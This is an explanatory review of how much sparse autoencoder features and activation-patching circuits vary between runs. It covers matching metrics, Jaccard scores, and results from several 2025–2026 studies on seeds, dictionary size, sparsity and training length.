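# Run-to-run variability of learned features and discovered circuits

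## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and how two runs are compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by breaking its internals into parts. Its explanations are usually lists, either of the features a network represents (such as a pattern of internal activity that goes with legal citations) or of the circuits it uses (the few components that together carry out some task). Researchers produce both with automated procedures that depend on random numbers, samples of text and chosen settings. Two people who run the same analysis on the same network might therefore get different answers.

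Two runs often do not find the same features or circuits, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a safety claim on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that it will never lie. That hope assumes there is one objective list. In the largest model they tested, only 30% of the features had a counterpart when they changed the random seed, so an auditor who finds no feature for deception may simply have a run that did not learn one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, makes a similar point about circuits and the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of how those systems reach decisions. A circuit in such a filing is useful only if a second analyst, given the same system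 and tool, would file a compatible one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also point out that if features change from run to run, people have to name them again each time.

### From neurons to features

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activations. The individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). The standard example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

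Researchers have recently disagreed about how bad the problem is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron detects this contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that in his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, where a pole is a neuron's positive or negative activity taken separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already traced circuits directly on neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Neurons have one clear advantage here, which is that they come with the network, so obtaining them requires no extra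 training and doesn't depend on a seed.

Most work on features nevertheless uses a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder on the left turns $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder on the right multiplies each coefficient by a direction, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get a reconstruction $\hat h$. A feature is one such direction together with its coefficient, and some papers call it a latent. The length of $z$ is the dictionary size, or width, and it usually far exceeds the length of $h$. For example, *Unstable Features,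 Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 16,384 features for GPT-2, an older language model whose activation vectors have 768 numbers.

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z).$$

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second term rewards sparsity, with $\alpha$ setting its relative weight. The original recipe uses an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active, but the penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, and the number of active features varies from token to token. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each input, setting the rest to zero. TopK was more accurate in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, where a TopK SAE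 with 64 active features explained 89% of the variance in the activations and an L1 SAE with about 62 explained 83%.

Neither version of the loss mentions meaning. It asks for a short, accurate sum, and two quite different dictionaries may supply equally good ones.

### Circuits and activation patching

A network is also a graph. Its components are mostly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Its connections carry each component's output to later components. A circuit is a subgraph that is said to carry out one task. The basic tool for finding which parts matter to the task is activation patching, in which researchers replace one component's activation with its value on another input and measure how the output changes.

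Indirect object identification is a standard test task in which a network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and a network might score it 3 points higher than "John". To measure one attention head's effect on this gap, researchers run the network on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and save the head's output. They then run the clean, original sentence again and patch in the saved output, overwriting the head's own. If the gap drops from 3 to 1, the head's effect is 1 − 3 = −2, and the head evidently carries information about who is giving. A drop to 2.9 would suggest that the head hardly matters. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect this way, as the gap in the patched run minus the gap in the clean run. Many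 tools do the opposite and restore a clean value inside a corrupted run.

Each prompt gives each connection one score. To get a circuit for the task, researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest. Computing the scores exactly takes two runs of the model per connection per prompt. GPT-2 small, the usual test model, has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Most studies therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which adds error.

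Researchers usually check a finished circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task when everything outside it is replaced or removed. High faithfulness does not make a circuit unique, because several different subgraphs may pass the same test. Sheng and Fu (2026) base their argument in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* on this point.

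### What can change between runs

A repeat of the analysis can depart from the original in a number of ways:

- The seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Gerasimov and colleagues feed every SAE the same activations in the same order, so their seed changes only the SAE's starting weights.
- The dictionary size, and how many features may be active at once.
- The training data of the SAE, both how much text and which text.
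- The task prompts for a circuit, including their wording and the corrupted sentences that supply the replacement activations.
- The discovery method. Analysts may patch exactly or estimate, insert a corrupted value or an average one, and score the output in several ways.
- The thresholds that decide how many connections enter a circuit, or how similar two features must be to count as the same.

Mahale varied seven of these choices for circuits in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published implementations, which gave 18,480 planned combinations. The SAE and circuit literatures also use the word "seed" differently. In Mahale's grid, the seed determines which prompts are sampled, so a result about seeds there is about data and cannot be compared with a result about an SAE's starting weights.

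*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction could stop training without knowing that the features were still changing.

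All the variation listed above occurs with the network under study frozen. Retraining that network changes the thing being explained, and the new network may well have different features. *PhysSAE* (2026) separates these two sources of variation in networks that solve differential equations, by training each network from several seeds and then training three SAEs on every trained network. The share of features needed to account for most of the causal effect was stable across network seeds, but the individual SAE features were not stable across SAE seeds.

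Runs may disagree because the procedure is noisy, in which case more data or better optimisation would bring them together. They may also disagree because the problem lacks identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data and perfect optimisation would not single out one answer. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if the runs share an objective, the samples are large enough to represent it, training reaches the minimum, and the minimum is unique apart from the order of the features. More data does not make the minimum unique. Méloux and colleagues write that non-identifiability would produce large variation in circuits, but that such variation does not prove it, because finite samples and approximation error also produce variation.

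### Matching features

Reordering an SAE's features, with each encoder row moved together with its decoder column, does not change the function the SAE computes. Feature 812 in one SAE therefore has no special relation to feature 812 in another, and any comparison of two SAEs must begin by matching their features.

Researchers measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They then pair features by one of two rules. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in the first dictionary with the feature in the second that has the highest cosine with it, so two features can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.

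A toy case with three directions in each dictionary separates the rules. Let the first dictionary hold $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $a_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, and the second $b_1 = (0, 0.28, 0.96)$, $b_2 = (0.96, 0.28, 0)$ and $b_3 = (0, 1, 0)$. All have length 1, and their cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| $a_3$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

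Pairing features by position, down the diagonal, gives a mean cosine of 0.31, which wrongly suggests that the dictionaries have little in common. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, and $a_3$ with $b_1$, all with cosines above 0.9. One-to-one matching can use $b_2$ only once. The best total, 2.52, comes from pairing $b_2$ with $a_1$, which leaves $a_2$ paired with $b_3$ at 0.60.

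Whether 0.60 counts as a match depends on the threshold, which is usually 0.7. At 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching from the first dictionary finds counterparts for all three features, while one-to-one matching finds them for two. The nearest-neighbour result also depends on which dictionary the matching starts from. Starting from the second dictionary, it finds counterparts for only two of the three features, because the best partner for $b_3$ is $a_2$ at 0.60.

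Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it contributes. Paulo and Belrose run the one-to-one matching separately on each, and call a feature shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. On real dictionaries, the choice of matching rule matters less than the toy case suggests. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same proportion of shared features with nearest neighbours, and when Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest-neighbour to one-to-one matching, the sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

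The choice of summary score matters much more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the mean of each feature's highest cosine, the fraction of features whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that pass the stricter encoder-and-decoder test. Song and colleagues prefer the mean cosine after one-to-one matching, with no threshold. In the toy case, starting from the first dictionary, the mean highest cosine is 0.95, the fraction above 0.7 is 100%, and the score of Song and colleagues is 0.84, for the same six vectors. A mean of 0.80 could come from a dictionary in which every pair has a cosine of 0.80 and clears the 0.7 threshold, or from one in which 60% of pairs match perfectly and the rest, at 0.50, fall below it. Scores of different types from different papers should therefore not be ranked together.

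A single pair of runs also gives only a yes or no for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues get something finer by training many SAEs that differ only in seed. They choose one as the anchor and count, for each of its features, how many of the $N$ other runs contain a close counterpart:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a feature at cosine} \ge 0.7}{N}.$$

This estimates the feature's reappearance probability, the chance that it has a close counterpart in an independently trained SAE. Their main experiment has 96 SAEs, so $N$ is 95, and a feature that reappears in 76 of the others scores 0.80. They call a feature stable if it scores at least 0.95 (here, 91 or more runs) and unstable if it scores at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

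The 0.7 threshold corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, but a cosine that high is very unlikely to arise by chance in high dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Paulo and Belrose also found that the cosines of matched features cluster around two values, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less than it would if they were evenly spread. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types did not change.

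A weakness of cosine similarity is that it compares only directions. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three possible meanings of "the same feature": the same direction, activity on the same inputs, or the same effect on the network's output. They prove that direction and activity can disagree completely, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. For example, if two SAEs each split the same direction between a feature for prose and a feature for computer code, the prose feature of one and the code feature of the other have a cosine of 1 but never fire together.

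Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features from different SAE seeds affect the output of two image models in the same way. Li removed a feature from the network's activations, separately removed its one-to-one match in another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so chance pairing doesn't explain the passes.

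Li's analysis also allows a rough check on the 0.7 threshold. At the layer where the removal happens, before later layers transform it, the same error equals $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their activity agrees across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. If $c = 0.7$ and activity agrees perfectly, the error is 0.51 even at the most favourable $r$, which is twice the limit. The error at that layer can be within the limit only if the cosine is at least 0.87. So two features that barely count as shared have recognisably similar directions but are not interchangeable.

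### Comparing circuits

Circuits are easier to line up. Both runs choose from the same fixed set of connections in the same network, so there is nothing to match. The standard score is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 10 edges that share 6 have 14 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 6/14, or 0.43. This is stricter than a plain percentage, which would give 60%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if it averages at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamplings of the data. Circuits of 10 edges would have to share 9 to reach that threshold, because sharing 8 gives only 0.67. The index also penalises differences in size. A circuit of 10 edges contained entirely in a circuit of 100 scores 0.10, even though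 the two don't contradict each other. The index also counts every edge equally, so circuits with a stable core and variable peripheral edges can score as low as circuits that vary throughout.

A Jaccard index means little until one knows what chance would give. Hanna et al. (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, treat the problem like drawing balls from an urn. If the network has $|E|$ edges and two circuits pick $|E_1|$ and $|E_2|$ of them at random, the probability that they share exactly $m$ is

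$$p(m) = \frac{\binom{|E_2|}{m}\binom{|E|-|E_2|}{|E_1|-m}}{\binom{|E|}{|E_1|}},$$

and on average they share $|E_1||E_2|/|E|$. For two circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, that is 1.2 edges and a Jaccard index of about 0.003. Mahale's circuits averaged 0.14, some 45 times the chance level for a circuit of median size. This sounds impressive, but Mahale does not make much of it, and rightly so. When chance is that close to zero, circuits can beat it many times over and still disagree about most of their edges.

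When the pool of candidates is small, by contrast, two runs can score high by chance. If each run keeps 10 candidates out of 12, they must share at least 8 and cannot score below 0.67. Sheng and Fu found a similar problem in small networks trained to choose steps in formal proofs. They grouped connections by type and compared the top 10 groups. Repeated extraction from the same network scored 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selection.

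The way ties are broken can greatly change the measured overlap. Sheng and Fu compared the top 10 attention heads in two versions of their network, one ordinary and one with most of its weights held at zero, and got an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in their listed order, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

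A Jaccard index from one pair of circuits is one sample from a distribution of possible values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares pairs of circuits extracted from the same band of inputs with pairs from different bands, in five Pythia language models. Same-band pairs have a higher Jaccard index on average, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. When one pair of each type is picked at random, the same-band pair has the higher index only 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. An experimenter with one extraction per condition would therefore get the order wrong in about 15% to 35% of comparisons.

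## Features learned from different random seeds

Before 2025, the evidence on how much the seed matters was mixed. Some studies had found that fairly small SAEs of the older kind, with an L1 penalty, shared more than 90% of their features when trained on GPT-2 from different seeds. But Marks and colleagues had improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and forcing their features to align, which suggested that such SAEs may not agree well on their own. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that larger TopK SAEs shared far less than 90% of their features. Instability across seeds is now a well-known problem, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists it among the failure modes of SAEs, along with features that never fire.

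### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose first compared two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

This figure comes from a strict test in which the encoder and decoder matchings must agree. The two matchings disagreed mostly on features that had no good partner. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 where they agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed.

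Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in total, and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, and a large group hardly ever does. As more SAEs are compared, the share of features without a counterpart falls, and a curve that levels off above zero fits this decline much better than one that falls to zero, though nine runs are too few to tell where it would level off.

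The largest model the paper tested was Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Both the model and the dictionary were larger than in the earlier comparisons, though the ratio of dictionary size to activation size was the same, so this result can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size. The paper concludes that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, and that a dictionary is best seen as one useful way of decomposing the activations. Many of the features that didn't recur had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses features that an analyst would want.

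### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs to estimate each feature's reappearance probability. Their main experiment uses TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, trained on 1 billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. The mean reappearance probability is about 0.75.

The distribution has a tall peak near 1 and a smaller, separate one near 0. About 52% of features are stable and 10% are unstable by the 0.95 and 0.05 cut-offs. Since the overall mean is 0.75, the other 38% must average around 0.6, but more than a thousand of them lie just below the upper cut-off, between 0.90 and 0.95. The nine-seed result had implied this kind of spread.

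Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable. The recurrence of features in the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on what the network has learned, rather than on the SAE recipe or matching rule alone.

At first sight the 75% here contradicts the 42% of Paulo and Belrose. The two are the same kind of number, because the average chance that a feature has a counterpart in another run equals the average share of features that have one. But the experiments differ in several ways:

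- Gerasimov and colleagues compare decoder directions only, and let two features share a partner.
- They study GPT-2 instead of Pythia-160M.
- Their dictionary is half the size.
- Their activations come from the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs that a network carries forward, instead of from one MLP.

Another of their results suggests that the model and the dictionary size do not fully explain the difference. On layer 7 of a version of Pythia-160M, with the same number of features that Paulo and Belrose used (32,768), 57% of features were stable, meaning that each recurs in at least 95% of runs. Two runs must therefore share at least 54% of their features on average, still well above 42%. The looser test probably explains part of the remaining gap, and the place in the network and the training text may explain the rest.

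### Types of SAE and the price of stability

How much the learned features vary between seeds depends strongly on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. The ReLU type sets negative coefficients to zero and relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature.

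| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
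| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 62 active features, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately than the TopK SAE does. Even with 91 active features, its reconstruction is slightly less accurate than that of a TopK SAE with 32.

However, the tradeoff between stability and accuracy varies by architecture. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains exactly as much variance as TopK with 80, but its share of unstable features is about a third as large. TopK and BatchTopK give nearly indistinguishable results, so Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the instability comes mainly from the hard limit on the number of active features, regardless of how that limit is applied.

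### Dictionary size

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the clearest figures on dictionary size in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, where each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole text. They then retrained three of the SAEs with another seed and counted how many decoder directions they could pair one-to-one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

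| Dictionary size | $k$ | Matched features | Share matched | Unmatched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% | 42 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 532 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 14,912 |

The matched share falls as the dictionary grows, but the number of matched features rises. The largest SAE finds about five times as many recurring features as the middle one, but also 28 times as many that do not recur. Someone who wants a short list to rely on might therefore prefer a smaller SAE, while someone who wants to miss as little as possible might prefer the largest. The largest SAE also has twice the $k$ of the others, which probably accounts for some of the fall in matched share from 87% to 54.5%.

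Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap in larger dictionaries. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are less tidy. They tested three layers in each of three models with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features. Between the smallest and largest size, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, but the unstable share rose in only five. At layer 4 of GPT-2 the unstable share dropped from 22% to 9%, while at layer 7 of Pythia-160M it jumped from 6% to 47%. A larger dictionary therefore usually has a smaller stable share, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and layer. (These are all comparisons between SAEs of equal size. Whether a small dictionary's features survive in a larger one is a separate matter.)

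The share of unstable features also varies with depth. With 16,384 features, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 in GPT-2, and from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-160M.

### The number of active features

In the TopK rows of the first table, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 more than doubles the unstable share. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested $k$ up to 256 in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, using three seeds and 1 billion tokens. The share of stable features was 64.2% at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

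Their definition of "stable" is more lenient than the one used so far. It requires a match in both other seeds, and a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass 64% of the time. The 64.2% is therefore not directly comparable with the 52.2% for GPT-2.

Features that never fire partly explain the collapse at $k = 256$. By the end of training, they made up 69% of the features in those SAEs. But when Lim and colleagues counted only the features that do fire, the stable share rose to just 16%. A matching threshold recalibrated for each dictionary gave 13% to 15%. The size of Pythia-70m's activation vectors, which have only 512 numbers, may also matter. An SAE that can use 256 directions to describe 512 numbers is hardly sparse, and it can probably describe them about equally well in many different ways.

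Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched features have similar activity. For SAEs with $k = 64$ or $k = 128$, they correlated each stable feature's activity with that of its best and second-best matches in another seed. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. This supports the 0.7 threshold, at least for features that pass it in every seed.

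Lim and colleagues mainly wanted to predict which features will recur without doing a second training run. A simple classifier using six statistics from a single SAE does this fairly well. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it uses only how often each feature fires. The best single predictor is how close a feature is to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Features in crowded regions recur more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m also works on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

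### Training length

Longer training makes SAE features more reproducible across seeds, up to a point. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with $k = 64$ and found that, among features that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. Briefly trained SAEs can therefore make the method look far less reproducible than it is.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a wider range, from 10 million to 10 billion training tokens, in their main GPT-2 setting. The unstable share of features fell early on and then levelled off, dropping only from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share was still rising at the end, but at a slowing rate. This suggests that a minority of features would remain unstable under any training budget people are likely to use.

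### Accurate reconstruction comes first

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that features keep changing long after reconstruction has become accurate. They scored reconstruction by its effect on the language model's predictions, where 1 means the model predicts as well as with its own activations and 0 means it predicts as badly as with the activations set to zero. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the score at 5 million tokens was on average only 0.007 below that of the reference SAEs, which were trained on 500 million. But the rate of strict feature matches with the reference was only 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

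The other models show the same pattern. Between 5 and 50 million tokens, strict matches rose from 1% to 18% for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, and from 2% to 15% on Pythia-160M. ReLU SAEs started higher, and their strict matches on Gemma-2-2B rose from 28% to 47%.

The early SAEs score much higher under a looser criterion, which requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings give a feature the same partner. At 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK features on Gemma-2-2B already met it. But the two features can still be unalike, because a one-to-one matching has to give every feature some partner. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small-data SAE responded to medical words, such as those about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

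The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues also helps narrow down why different seeds produce different features. Its four conditions are a shared objective, large enough samples, training that reaches the minimum, and a minimum that is unique apart from the order of the features. Two runs that differ only in their starting weights have the same objective and the same sample, so sampling error cannot explain why their features differ. Either training stops short of the minimum, or several dictionaries do equally well. Paulo and Belrose favour the first explanation because the SAE loss is not convex, so it has many local minima, and different starting points can lead to different ones. They add that one might still have expected those minima to share more features than they do. Neither the theorem nor an overlap percentage is enough to determine which explanation is correct.

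### The case that consistency is attainable

Song and colleagues replied to the pessimistic reading in May 2025. They argue that researchers should treat consistency across runs as a standard measure of an SAE's quality and try to improve it, rather than accept instability as inevitable. They think even someone who regards a dictionary as merely a useful decomposition should want another training run to produce the same parts.

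Their proposed score, the mean cosine after one-to-one matching, has the full name pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ features it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|.$$

Here $a_i$ is a decoder direction in the first dictionary and $\pi$ assigns it a partner in the second. Because of the absolute value, two opposite directions count as a perfect match.

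The argument starts from a theorem about sparse coding. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most $k$ active features, and neither can produce the same vector from two different sparse combinations. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their features. Song and colleagues point out that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards these conditions.

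Real SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. They do not reconstruct perfectly, and the theorem uses $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ data points, a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 features with 64 active. This bound is far from tight, though. In a toy problem with 16 true features, 3 active at a time, the bound is 940,800 points, but Song and colleagues used only 50,000. Their TopK SAEs still recovered the true features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

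Consistency dropped when the dictionary was the wrong size for the problem. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the SAEs recovered the true features well (0.95), but the PW-MCC between two runs was only 0.77. Part of this gap arises because the recovery score counts one match per true feature and ignores the 80 surplus features, while PW-MCC includes them. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, recovery fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60. The first case affects how to interpret the overlap figures, because it shows that two runs can disagree about many features even when each has recovered the true ones well.

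On a real model, Pythia-160M, the best TopK SAEs, which had 16,384 features and were trained on 500 million tokens, reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This is good evidence that sensible settings help, but 0.80 is the average similarity of matched features, not the share of features that recur. Song and colleagues report that 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can have passed the usual threshold of 0.7. The average implies that at least about half passed it. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical user would get.

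The average also obscures a large difference between rare and common features. The 127 rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the 33 most frequent had 0.96. Safety auditors might well care most about something that happens rarely, such as deception, and the average gives little information about how well rare features match.

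Feature pairs with higher cosine similarity tended to be closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each feature in a pair and rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and separately Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. Dead and nearly dead features may explain the disagreement. The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had many features that rarely fired, which lowered the average consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives features that have stopped firing, which may have prevented this problem in their ReLU SAEs. The two studies that favored ReLU also compared the types at similar sparsity, which Song and colleagues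 did not set out to do, so their finding is better supported as an answer to which type is more stable at a given sparsity.

### Shared seeds and shared data order

A comparison of two SAEs can also overstate how reliably their features match if both were trained from the same random seed. Gemma Scope is a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and researchers often use it instead of training their own. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose warn that the matching probably worked because of the shared seed.

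In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the small-data SAEs and the reference almost certainly also started from the same weights. Of the three matched pairs the study gives as examples, two have the same index number in both SAEs (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). Index numbers are arbitrary across independent runs, so with at least 16,384 features, even one such match would be very unlikely. The study's 29% therefore measures the effect of having less data, and SAEs that also had different seeds would presumably agree even less.

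Runs with different seeds can also share their data order. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each kept the tokens and their order the same across seeds. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but two teams working separately would hardly ever do it, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it likely makes their seeds easier to match. Peng and colleagues may be an exception, because their training code draws batches at random, so a new seed probably changed the data order too. With 4,096 features, they still matched 87%.

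## Features learned at different dictionary sizes

Researchers have to choose an SAE's dictionary size before training, without knowing how many features the network has, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The choice would matter little if a larger dictionary kept every feature of a smaller one and only added finer versions of them. Researchers could then train the largest SAE their compute allows.

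Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no single dictionary size provides a canonical set of units. They define a canonical set as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They found that larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones miss altogether, and also split or recombine features that the smaller ones learned.

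### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per feature, a researcher can add a term from another SAE trained on the same activations and check whether the sum gets closer to the original. Leask and colleagues call this SAE stitching. They applied it to eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. For the two smallest SAEs, the steps are:

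1. Insert one feature from the 1,536-feature SAE into the 768-feature SAE and measure the change in reconstruction error.
2. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the small SAE lacked, and counts as novel. If the error rises, the small SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice. This makes it a reconstruction feature.
3. Look for a shortcut, because testing every combination of features would take too long. Features whose highest cosine with the small dictionary is below 0.7 mostly lower the error, so this cut-off sorts the rest.
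4. Add all the novel features. Then swap each group of similar features in the small SAE for its counterparts in the large one, until the small SAE has turned into the large one.

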